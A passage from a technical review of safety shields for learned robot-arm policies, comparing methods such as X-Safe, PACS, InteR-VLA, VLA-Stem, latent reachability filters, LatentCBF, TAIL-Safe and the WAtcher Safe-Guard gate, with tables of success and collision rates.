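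If X-Safe can't find a good enough polytope in 12 rounds, it moves the arm towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the last polytope. This fallback takes the arm away from nearby obstacles instead of stopping it beside them.

### More interventions, less disturbance

Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL on the can task, using the diffusion policy that RAIL's developers provided. They ran 200 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

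| | Task success | Colliding steps | Mean steps | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 | none |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 | 22.5% |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 | 54.2% |

X-Safe intervened more than twice as often as RAIL but lowered the policy's success rate by 7 points, compared with 20 for RAIL. The two methods count very different events as interventions. X-Safe counts every step it shortens, even if the step was safe and the change was tiny. The arm still moves in the direction the policy chose, only more slowly. RAIL intervenes only when a plan fails its check, but it then discards the plan and stops the arm, often in a place where the policy will propose the same plan again. An intervention rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a shield disturbs the policy unless the size of the corrections is also reported.

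X-Safe's advantage also depended heavily on its fallback, even though the fallback was active in only 4% of steps. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a simple stop, task success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles. That is below RAIL's 53.2%, so masking alone doesn't explain the advantage.

The comparison doesn't include safe success rates, and the plain policy's 73.3% counts episodes in which it pushed clutter aside. In the original tests of RAIL, a quarter of the diffusion policy's successes were unsafe, so both shields probably reduce safe successes by less than these figures suggest. Beaudin and colleagues don't explain why RAIL did worse here than in its developers' own tests, where it had no collisions and a success rate of 68%.

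A further test ran X-Safe on a physical xArm7, with a cylinder in the usual path of a policy trained without one. Without X-Safe, the arm completed 13 of 25 runs but hit the cylinder in all 25. With X-Safe, it completed 11 of 25 without any collisions, although successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. The remaining runs failed because of livelock, in which the arm keeps moving but makes no progress. The fallback repeatedly moved the arm away from the cylinder, and the policy moved it back.

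### Corrections lead to unfamiliar states

The livelock is one case of a problem that affects most shields for imitation policies. The policy learned which action to take in the states that appeared in its demonstrations. A correction can move the arm outside those states, such as far to the left of the usual path, where the policy's output is unreliable. The policy may then propose a worse action, which requires another correction and can move the arm even further from the demonstrated states. The AEGIS paper also reports this problem.

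Not every correction does this. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) added a corrective layer to π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and tested it on three pick-and-place tasks. Average success stayed about the same. Success rose on the easiest task, where the plain policy often pushed the gripper into the table. The corrective layer kept the gripper off the table, which improved the grasp and probably brought the arm closer to the demonstrated motion. Success fell on the hardest task, which had the most obstacles.

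Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, describe the problem as a difference between how often each state occurs in the demonstrations and how often it occurs when the policy runs behind the shield. The larger the difference, the more time the robot spends in states for which it has little or no training. Developers can reduce the difference by designing a shield that keeps the robot in familiar states, or by collecting demonstrations of the states the shield leads to.

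### PACS brakes along the intended path

Römer and colleagues chose the first way. Their shield, PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), changes only the arm's speed, not its path. They presented it at ICRA 2026, a robotics conference.

PACS turns the policy's action chunk into a smooth trajectory that passes through every position in the chunk as fast as the joints allow. A thousand times a second, it checks a short stretch of this trajectory followed by a stop along the same path. If the check succeeds, the arm continues. Otherwise it brakes, then resumes from where it stopped once the person has moved away.

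The delay should have little effect on the policy, because its inputs are camera images and joint angles, not speeds. These inputs are much the same whether the arm follows its usual path slowly or at full speed. Slowing the arm works less well if the policy receives several past observations, which together indicate speed, or if the task has its own timing, such as picking objects off a moving belt.

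PACS can enforce two kinds of rule from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people. The first requires the arm to be stationary whenever contact is possible. The second permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is too low to hurt the person. Römer and colleagues used limits of 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand the arm could trap, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the part of the arm that makes contact has an effective mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 cm per second.

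Römer and colleagues tested PACS in simulation on three standard tasks while a ball moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns. The table shows task success over 100 episodes.

| | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with its usual controller | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| PACS with braking switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% |
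| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% |
| Version that plans one action at a time, no contact allowed | 97% | 26% | 0% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Braking itself had almost no effect on success. The loss came from converting the policy's gripper commands into joint motions, which lowered success on the nut task by 40 points even with braking switched off. Planning a trajectory through the whole chunk also helped, because a shield that handles one action at a time has to stop at every position or skip some, which lowered success by 28 points on average.

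The barrier filter's average of 4% is much worse than such filters have achieved elsewhere. AEGIS, for example, raised π0.5's success on SafeLIBERO, where the obstacle stood still. Here, a moving ball could repeatedly push the arm off its path. The low average is probably due as much to this setting and this implementation as to barrier functions in general.

Römer and colleagues then ran three tasks on a physical Franka arm, with 30 episodes per row of the table. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person took away green ones, and no contact was allowed. In the handover task, it took a block from a person's hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. SmolVLA is a small VLA policy.

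| | Success, plain | Success, with PACS | Steps in violation, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS there were no violations, so every success was a safe success, while the plain policy had a violation in every episode and therefore no safe successes. A violation was counted whenever the arm moved too fast at a moment when the worst possible human movement could have caused contact, so it did not necessarily mean that the arm hit someone. PACS enforces exactly this criterion, so its perfect score shows mainly that the program ran correctly and on time. The more informative result is that enforcing the criterion barely reduced task success.

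On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also compared PACS with a barrier filter. PACS succeeded in 80% of episodes and the barrier filter in 43%. Their plot of the gripper's paths shows that PACS kept the gripper within the region that the demonstrations covered. The barrier filter often pushed the gripper outside it, and the policy either failed to return or took several seconds to do so. This is some of the most direct evidence that unfamiliar states cause the failures, although the plot shows only a selection of episodes.

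### When braking can't help

Braking resolves a conflict only if the other object moves away. If a carton is in the arm's path, PACS stops the arm in front of it. The next camera image shows the same scene, and a policy that learned only the direct route outputs that route again, so the arm stays safe but never finishes its task. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

A stopped arm can also still hurt people. Under the no-contact rule, a stationary arm counts as safe even if someone walks into it, which is reasonable for a smooth arm but less so for one holding a knife or a hot pan.

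### Demonstrations of other routes

The arm has to leave its usual path to get past the carton, then finish the task from wherever the detour ends. Huang and colleagues' method, InteR-VLA (intervention robustness for VLA), prepares the policy for this. The shield is an AEGIS-style barrier filter around the gripper, and the method changes only the demonstrations.

They collected 50 ordinary demonstrations of each task, then added 150 more of one of three kinds. The first kind was again ordinary, with obstacles in view but never in the way. The second, called diverse, also had no obstacle in the way, but the person guiding the arm took curved routes or passed to the left or right of the usual one. In the third, called multimodal, an obstacle blocked the path and the person went over it or around either side.

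Huang and colleagues justify this with a short proof. They measure the difference between two distributions by summing the differences over all states, which gives a number from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Suppose the ordinary demonstrations differ from the shielded runs by 1.6 and the diverse ones by 1.0. A training set of 50 ordinary and 150 diverse demonstrations then differs from the shielded runs by at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.15. Mixing in demonstrations that are closer to the shielded runs therefore always brings the whole set closer. Because the proof doesn't show that any particular demonstrations are closer, or that a policy trained on a closer set succeeds more often, the case for the method depends on the experiments. The proof also treats the states in the shielded runs as fixed, although they change when the policy does.

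The experiments used a physical Franka arm, two VLA policies (π0.5 and GR00T N1.5) and two tasks (putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer). An obstacle blocked the direct path in every episode. Each reported number comes from 20 episodes.

| | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, task success | 30% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| No filter, safe success | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
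| Filter, ordinary demonstrations | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Filter, diverse demonstrations | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, multimodal demonstrations | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, so task success and safe success are the same in the last three rows. With the filter on, π0.5 completed one of 20 episodes when trained on ordinary demonstrations, and most episodes when trained on the same number of demonstrations along different routes. This difference is far too large to be chance, but the differences between diverse and multimodal demonstrations are too small to tell from 20 episodes which is better.

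The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 added demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still achieved safe success on the sponge task 60% of the time with the multimodal set and 50% with the diverse one. At a fixed number of demonstrations, safe success rose with the number of ways round the obstacle. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations and 100 multimodal sponge demonstrations reached 65% on the drawer task, compared with 5% for a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations.

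Huang and colleagues also tested obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types or positions. In every test, safe success was at least 20 percentage points higher with either new demonstration set than with the ordinary one. When two obstacles blocked the sponge task or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object blocked the drawer, safe success was still at least 55% with the new sets, compared with 0% on the sponge task and 5% on the drawer task with ordinary demonstrations.

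The policy still needs the filter after training on varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter on the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of episodes after diverse training and 65% after multimodal training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

The method is less convenient than using a shield alone, because someone has to collect new demonstrations and fine-tune the policy on them. The demonstrations also have to cover the kinds of deviation the shield causes. Huang and colleagues varied the path because their filter deflects it, but a shield that also rotates the gripper might require varied rotations as well. An alternative is to train the policy with the filter switched on, which Beaudin and colleagues recommend for X-Safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, so that the policy learns to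 avoid unnecessary overrides.

### VLA-Stem, a learned module that follows the policy

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA policy unchanged and trains a second, much smaller network to carry out its plans. The policy's action chunk becomes a reference path for the gripper. At every step, the small network receives this path, the arm's position, and the centre and size of each nearby obstacle, and outputs the action the arm executes. The network can wait for an obstacle to pass, as PACS does, or steer round it, as a barrier filter does.

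Zou and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for finishing the task and staying near the reference path and a penalty for collisions. The path reward depends on the distance to the nearest part of the path, counting only the path from the point already reached onwards. This lets the network pause or make a detour and then continue, whereas a reward for matching the policy's position at each moment would fall whenever the network waited. On a task of putting household objects in a container, average success was 63% with the path reward and 30% with a reward for copying the policy's action at each step.

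A detour may also leave the arm far from the path, where the network's inputs don't contain enough information to resume the task. Zou and colleagues therefore train a teacher network first, which also receives the target object's exact position. They then train the final network, which lacks this information, to imitate the teacher while continuing its own reinforcement learning. Without the teacher, average success on the container task was 14%.

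VLA-Stem was compared with several alternatives on three simulated tasks, using π0.5 as the policy. One alternative fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of obstacle avoidance. Two others added AEGIS-style filters, one around only the gripper and the other around parts of the arm as well. The table averages results over six settings of 3,200 episodes each, three with stationary obstacles and three with moving ones.

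| | Safe success | Collision | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain π0.5 | 6.1% | 74.2% | 19.7% |
| Fine-tuned π0.5 | 17.1% | 46.0% | 36.9% |
| Filter around the gripper | 23.7% | 28.6% | 47.7% |
| Filter around gripper and arm | 23.3% | 26.3% | 50.5% |
| VLA-Stem | 52.8% | 20.9% | 26.3% |

VLA-Stem succeeded safely more than twice as often as the filters, mainly because it completed tasks where the filters stayed safe but failed. Zou and colleagues found that the filters' small corrections near an object often spoiled the grasp. With moving obstacles, some filtered episodes avoided a collision only because the task failed before the arm reached the dangerous part. Without obstacles, VLA-Stem did slightly better than the plain policy on all three tasks, so the extra network didn't harm ordinary operation.

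VLA-Stem and the filters both received exact obstacle positions from the simulator, but VLA-Stem had a training advantage in this comparison. Its network trained for about 82 million simulated steps with a reward for completing the tasks, and it learned to handle the same kinds of obstacle that appeared in the test. The filters only had their settings tuned on a set of validation episodes. Some of VLA-Stem's better results may therefore come from extra practice at the tasks rather than a better way of handling obstacles. Its gain from 61% to 71% on the container task without obstacles suggests that the practice helped.

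VLA-Stem also has no guarantee. Nothing checks the small network's output, and the arm still collided in a fifth of the simulated episodes. Zou and colleagues also ran 15 trials per task and setting on a physical UR7e arm, using printed markers to locate the obstacles. Collisions fell from 73–100% of trials to 20–40%, and safe success rose from at most 20% to 47–60%. A braking check like that of PACS could in principle run after the small network and stop the arm when the network makes a mistake, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

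## Filters learned in the latent space of a world model

Most of the shields described so far judge an action by how close it brings the arm, or something the arm holds, to an obstacle. Some accidents have no such measure. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out, but nobody can write a formula for how close a bag is to spilling, because that depends on the folds of the bag, the speed of the lift and the position of sweets that the cameras can't see. But it is easy to tell from a picture whether sweets are lying on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that learns from such pictures.

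### World models

A world model is a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. Its encoder compresses the current camera images and the robot's joint or gripper readings into a set of numbers called the latent state. Its transition model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Developers train the network on recordings of the robot, without giving it the positions of objects. A program can then apply the transition model repeatedly to predict the results of a sequence of actions without moving the robot.

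These predictions get worse with every step, so in one experiment Nakamura and colleagues stopped each imagined sequence after 25 steps and started again from a recorded image.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A spill can become unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag, so the filter has to recognise states outside the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for finding them. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure and positive otherwise. The value V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies

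V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. If V(s) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. The safety policy always chooses the action with the highest V(s′).

For a large latent state, nobody can compute V exactly, so developers train a network to approximate it by reinforcement learning. They use a discounted version of the equation:

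V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The discount γ is slightly below 1. It ensures that repeated updates, called backups, converge on a single value function.

Take a bag with three possible states. It can be gripped but still upright, tipping, or spilled. A robot with a gripped bag can hold still or yank the bag, which makes it tip. Once the bag is tipping, every action leads to a spill. With γ = 0.9 and the margins as the first estimates of the values, one backup gives:

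| State | Margin | Best next state | Value after one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripped | 1 | gripped | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 |
| Tipping | 0.5 | spilled | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.85 |
| Spilled | −1 | spilled | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1 |

A second backup doesn't change the values. The tipping bag has a positive margin because nothing has spilled yet, but its value is negative. The gripped bag keeps its value of 1 because the robot can hold still. If yanking were the only option, its value would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.85) = −0.665.

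The discount also reduces the effect of distant failures on the value function. Suppose the bag passes through several tipping states before it spills, each with a margin of 0.5. The value k steps before the spill is then 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.9^k, which is negative up to ten steps ahead but positive at eleven, although the spill is just as certain. With γ = 0.995, the value stays negative up to about 219 steps ahead.

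At run time, the filter uses the world model to predict the state that the policy's action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the safety policy's action. An exact value function would allow a threshold of zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on their physical arm to allow for errors and delays.

### Learning from labelled failures

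For the bag task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 motions of a Franka arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person guided it to grasp the bag without spilling, and in 150 the person spilled the sweets. They marked by hand which images showed a spill. A small classifier learned to output a positive margin for the latent states of safe images and a negative margin for those of images that showed a spill.

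Training the value function and the safety policy entirely inside the world model caused no further spills and required no demonstrations of how to rescue a tipping bag. But the world model can predict a spill only if its training data include spills, so someone has to cause accidents deliberately. A new kind of failure also requires a new value function.

### Results against the plain policy

Nakamura and colleagues first used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because this problem is small enough to solve exactly. The latent filter received camera images and the car's heading, while a comparison filter received the car's exact position. Each filter's safety policy started from 250 states in which a perfect controller could avoid a collision. The latent filter's policy avoided a collision from 240 of them and the comparison filter's from 246, so learning from images lowered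 the success rate only slightly here.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier reacted only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, but the value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The plain policy had learned with a penalty for toppling blocks. The table also includes SQRL, a filter that uses the same world model but estimates the risk of failure instead of the worst margin. Each row covers 50 episodes.

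| | Safe success | A red block fell | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the failures from 18 to 10 without leaving any task unfinished. With so few episodes, part of that difference could be due to chance. SQRL was very sensitive to its risk limit, and halving the limit made the arm almost useless.

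For the bag task, Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy to make a dangerous grasp. They sealed the bag internally while recording the demonstrations, so the policy learned to lift it by the closed end. With an open bag and no filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those only one sweet fell. These counts include only runs in which the robot grasped the bag. They don't report how often the filtered policy then lifted it, so the filter may have prevented some spills by preventing the lift. With a second policy that had learned a safe grasp, one sweet fell in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 runs without it.

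### Why a hard switch stalls the robot

A later paper, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), shows that a filter that switches between two policies can stop the task altogether. Suppose the policy commands the robot to lift the bag by its closed end while moving it sideways. The filter replaces the whole command, including the harmless sideways part. At the next step the bag has barely moved, so the policy outputs much the same command and the filter replaces it again.

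LatentCBF, the filter in that paper, instead looks for the safe action closest to the policy's. It scores each action with Q, the value the robot can still keep after taking that action. An action is permitted if

Q(action) − ε ≥ α [Q(safest action) − ε]

where ε is a small allowance for errors. With α = 0.85, ε = 0.05 and a safest action worth 0.65, the filter permits any action worth at least 0.56. Like the barrier condition in AEGIS, this rule leaves less freedom as the robot gets closer to failure. The filter can score 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. If none qualifies, it uses the safety policy's action.

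The rule works only if the scores distinguish between actions, and the earlier filter's scores often don't. Its classifier learned to separate safe images from images of failures, so its margin is nearly constant within each class and jumps between them. The value function has the same jump, so almost every action gets the same high score until the robot is about to lose control.

LatentCBF smooths the margin with a gradient penalty. During training, it mixes the latent states of a safe image and a failed one in random proportions, and penalises the classifier if its output changes too steeply or too gently at the mixture. The margin then falls gradually between safety and failure, although people still label each image only as safe or failed. In a simulated driving task, the largest jump in the margin between steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, with no loss of accuracy.

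Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also prove that a smoother margin limits how steep the value function can be. If the same action never moves two nearby states further apart, the value function is no steeper than the margin. Contact can break this condition, because a tiny difference in grip may decide whether a bag slips. So the bound explains why the penalty should help, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth value function on a real arm.

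The scores also have to be accurate for the actions the task policy is likely to propose. If a value function is trained only on the safety policy's behaviour, its training data may not include any attempts to lift the bag. Half of LatentCBF's imagined training runs therefore follow the task policy. Without these runs, the filter produced erratic motions and let the bag spill in 20% of trials in a separate lifting test.

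The main hardware comparison used a policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe grasps. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues ran each version 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| | Spilled | Stalled without a spill | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Hard switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth filter without the gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

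The hard switch prevented every spill but didn't increase the number of safe lifts. LatentCBF more than doubled that number. The smooth filter without the penalty did no better than the hard switch, so searching for the nearest safe action is not enough without useful scores.

The averages depend on the choice of starting positions. From one position, the plain policy always lifted the bag safely, and no filter interfered. From another, the plain policy always spilled the sweets, but with LatentCBF all 20 runs ended in safe lifts. From the third, where the policy sometimes chose a safe grasp and sometimes an unsafe one, 60% of runs with LatentCBF still stalled. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues attribute some of these stalls to corrections that moved the arm into states the policy hadn't learned to handle, as happened with the filters in the previous section.

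### True positions and camera images

Training a separate value function for every kind of harm soon becomes impractical. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from August 2026, trains one value function for several constraints and gives it the current constraint as a sentence. The training uses an ordinary simulator rather than a world model. The value function's input is the average of the features that π0.5 computes from the images, the sentence and the arm's position.

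The developers also trained a version that receives the true positions of all objects and a code for the constraint. They tested both versions on the same 50 scenes per task. In two of the tasks, the arm had to move a block or wipe a dirty patch without hitting the named objects.

| | Block moved | Collision | Dirt wiped | Collision while wiping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
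| Filter given true positions | 60% | 46% | 9% | 48% |
| Filter given images | 40% | 46% | 6% | 72% |

When the filter used images instead of true positions, the robot completed fewer block tasks at the same collision rate, and the filter prevented far fewer collisions during wiping. The developers suspect that averaging the features discards information about where things are. Perception explains only part of the problem, because even with true positions the arm collided in almost half of the scenes and wiped hardly any dirt.

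It is also unclear whether the filter made the robot more likely to complete the task without a collision. The plain policy moved the block in every scene but collided in 76%, so its safe success rate was 24%. The paper reports task success and collisions separately, so the safe success rate of the filter with images could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

In a third task, the sentence named the block to grasp next, and the plain policy always chose the wrong one. With three blocks, the filter given images built the correct stack in 52% of scenes and the filter given positions in 48%, a difference of only two scenes. With four blocks, the rates were 0% with images and 14% with positions.

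Both versions learned from distances that the simulator supplied. Failures that can't be measured as a distance, such as spills, would need labels, so the developers tested whether vision-language models could provide them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy of eleven models, at 76%, but it recognised only 56% of the failures. Several others classified almost every image as safe. A value function trained on such labels would treat many failures as safe.

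### TAIL-Safe predicts whether the policy will finish

The value functions above assume that the safest possible controller takes over after the next action. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, presented at the robotics conference RSS, instead estimate what will happen if the existing policy continues. Their backup is

Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γQ(s′, the policy's next action) }

where h is a score for the current step. The score is high when the target object is in view, the scene resembles the demonstrations and the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network changes the importance of these criteria during the task, since the gripper has to hide the object at the moment of grasping. A negative Q predicts that the policy will fail, even if a better controller could still succeed.

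The examples of failure come from a digital copy of the workspace, which takes about 20 minutes to build from 100 photographs. Ahmed and Begum ran the policy in this copy about 500 times per task, moving objects and adding noise, and about 40% of the runs failed. On the physical robot, if an action has a negative Q, the filter adjusts it in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. This adjustment doesn't require a model of how the robot moves.

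Tests of TAIL-Safe confirm that a filter needs to do more than detect failures accurately. An ordinary classifier of safe and unsafe actions detected failures almost as well as TAIL-Safe, but its output was nearly flat in 97.4% of the unsafe cases. Following its slope produced a safe action only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. These figures use a reference value function to judge safety, not completed tasks.

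TAIL-Safe raised success from 20–25% to 100% in two tasks with a physical Franka arm, picking up a sweet and placing one in a bowl. Each figure reportedly comes from 50 runs, although 25% of 50 is not a whole number. These results measure task success rather than harm. The score does not account for the forearm or a nearby glass, so a run that knocks the glass over could still have a high Q throughout. TAIL-Safe would reduce accidents caused by failed grasps, but it doesn't replace a collision filter.

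### Small corrections in a robot hand

A robot hand turning an object between its fingers can drop it after a barely visible change in one finger's motion. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preventing this. One is reachability filtering, with either a hard switch or a smooth rule like LatentCBF's. The other is a residual filter, a network that adds a correction to every action of an unchanged policy.

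The residual filter learns by reinforcement learning in simulation. As long as the hand hasn't dropped the object, it receives a reward at each step of

1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/n)

where δ is the correction and n = 16 is the number of joints. Leaving the action alone earns 1, a larger correction earns less, and a drop ends all further reward. Training covers many values of the weight w, so an operator can later lower it to allow stronger corrections without retraining the network.

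The comparison used a simulated rubber duck, 1,024 parallel runs and 50 target positions per run. All the filters received the duck's position directly.

| | Targets reached | Drops per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92.1% | 9.1 |
| Hard switch | 79.3% | 8.2 |
| Smooth reachability filter, looser setting | 87.4% | 6.6 |
| Smooth reachability filter, stricter setting | 82.0% | 4.8 |
| Residual filter, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5 |

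Chuang and colleagues suggest that the residual filter does well because it can make a small correction to every action, whereas a reachability filter has to detect a dangerous action before it intervenes. But they trained the residual filter three times and deployed the version that reached the most targets. The three versions averaged 80.4%, slightly less than the stricter reachability filter achieved. Much of the residual filter's apparent advantage may therefore come from selecting the best version. A single object is also a narrow basis for ranking the methods.

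The tests on a physical hand are much more extensive but include only the residual filter. With four objects and exact positions from a motion-capture system, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, while the share of targets reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With a depth camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46 and targets reached from 71.8% to 66.7%. Most of the remaining drops involved a wineglass, which the hand dropped 51 times without the filter and 40 times with it. The camera-based estimates of the glass's position had large errors that hadn't occurred in simulation.

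### What remains of the guarantee

If the model and value function were exact, switching to the safety policy in time would keep the robot in the safe set. In a latent filter, the failure classifier, the world model and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect value function would guarantee safety only inside the world model. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter has no formal assurance, and the same applies to LatentCBF. The evidence for these filters, as for most research shields, is a count of failures in tests.

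In an unfamiliar scene, the filter can be too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. This error reduces performance but does not cause a collision.

The filter can also miss danger. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a lift known to spill the sweets, using bags that were new to the filter. It still prevented a spill when they changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. The sweets spilled with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one case, the filter began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. The encoder probably represented the new bags as similar to the old one, while the transition model predicted the old bag's motion.

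The language-conditioned filter had similar trouble with new objects. When the policy headed for the object to avoid, the collision rate in the block task was 26% with familiar objects and 52% with unfamiliar ones. In the wiping task, it rose from 38% to 56%.

The value function still outputs a number in such scenes, so a high value doesn't show that the filter models the situation correctly. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues recommend adding a detector for unfamiliar states. TAIL-Safe's comparison with the demonstrations is a simple version of this, but Ahmed and Begum limit their claim to objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of the training layout, and they found TAIL-Safe's predictions unreliable beyond that range.

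For the robot hand, the main problem on unfamiliar tasks was that the filter lowered the success rate. Chuang and colleagues mounted the hand on an arm and had it pick up a rubber duck and set it upright, a task that neither the policy nor the filter had been trained on. The hand succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it.

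## Rejecting risky actions, and the test against random rejection

The latent filters in the previous section replace a dangerous action with a safer one, so they need a safety policy or a way to search for alternatives. A gate only has to decide whether the robot may execute a proposed action chunk. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate called Safe-Guard and compares it with one that rejects chunks at random. The comparison is needed because any gate that makes a robot retreat will prevent some accidents just by making it act less.

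### Predicting the outcome of a chunk

WAtcher's policy is a world-action model, a network that generates both predicted video and robot commands. Its video part predicts the next camera frames, and its action part uses this prediction to produce a chunk of 16 commands. The video part stays fast by refining random noise into coarse frames in only two passes.

The frames that the policy predicts while choosing its actions may not match the final action chunk. WAtcher therefore runs the video part again with that chunk held fixed, which predicts the chunk's outcome without training a separate world model.

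Safe-Guard is a network with 1.7 million parameters, compared with a billion for the policy. It receives the current camera images, the predicted frames, the robot's joint positions and the 16 commands in the chunk. It outputs a risk score between 0 and 1 for each command and another for the whole chunk, and the highest of these 17 scores is the chunk's final risk score. The score for the whole chunk covers hazards that can't be seen in any single command, such as a slip that builds up gradually.

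The robot executes the chunk if the risk is below a threshold and retreats otherwise. In simulation, the gripper keeps its hold and the arm moves back towards the start of the last accepted chunk. The retreat has at most 16 steps of 0.02 radians per joint, so no joint turns by more than about 18 degrees. The policy then proposes a new chunk from fresh camera images. After three rejections in a row, the robot makes a protective stop. The policy takes 92 milliseconds per decision, and Safe-Guard adds 32 milliseconds.

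### Creating hazards to learn from

Demonstrations contain few accidents, so Shan and colleagues wrote a program that creates them. It puts a simulated robot into a state from an expert's demonstration, alters the next chunk of actions and executes it. Some alterations are general, such as shifting the motion, speeding it up or delaying one of two arms. Others aim to cause a particular accident. For example, the program can lower the gripper's target into the table, open the gripper slightly while it carries an object, or move a knife towards a person's hand.

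The label depends on what happens when the robot executes the chunk, not on how the program altered it. A chunk is risky if the robot or a held object hits something it shouldn't, if an object slips or falls, if the motion exceeds set limits, or if something dangerous gets too close to a person or an animal model. An altered chunk that causes none of these events counts as safe, even if the robot fails the task. A language model reviewed ambiguous cases, and the developers dropped any that remained unclear. In a blind audit of 300 random examples, two people agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

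The full dataset has 25,434 examples from two simulators and a physical UR7e arm, and 29% of them are risky. A person verified the labels for the examples from the arm.

### Detection accuracy

Shan and colleagues compared Safe-Guard with other monitors on 1,352 new examples, 613 of them hazardous. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe chunks accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

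| Monitor | Hazards detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score that needs no failure data | 39.2% | 10.8% | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Collision check with exact geometry | 48.3% | 3.9% | 72.2% | not given |
| Small network without images | 70.3% | 21.0% | 74.4% | 60.6% |
| Probe of the policy's internal features | 78.6% | 15.3% | 81.8% | 66.4% |
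| ContactGuard-style monitor | 86.1% | 10.7% | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter vision-language model | 88.3% | 9.3% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Safe-Guard | 92.5% | 8.1% | 92.1% | 75.9% |

For the trained monitors, balanced accuracy is an average over three training runs, while the detection and false-alarm rates come from one selected run. All the monitors with results on unseen tasks did worse on them, and Safe-Guard lost 16 points.

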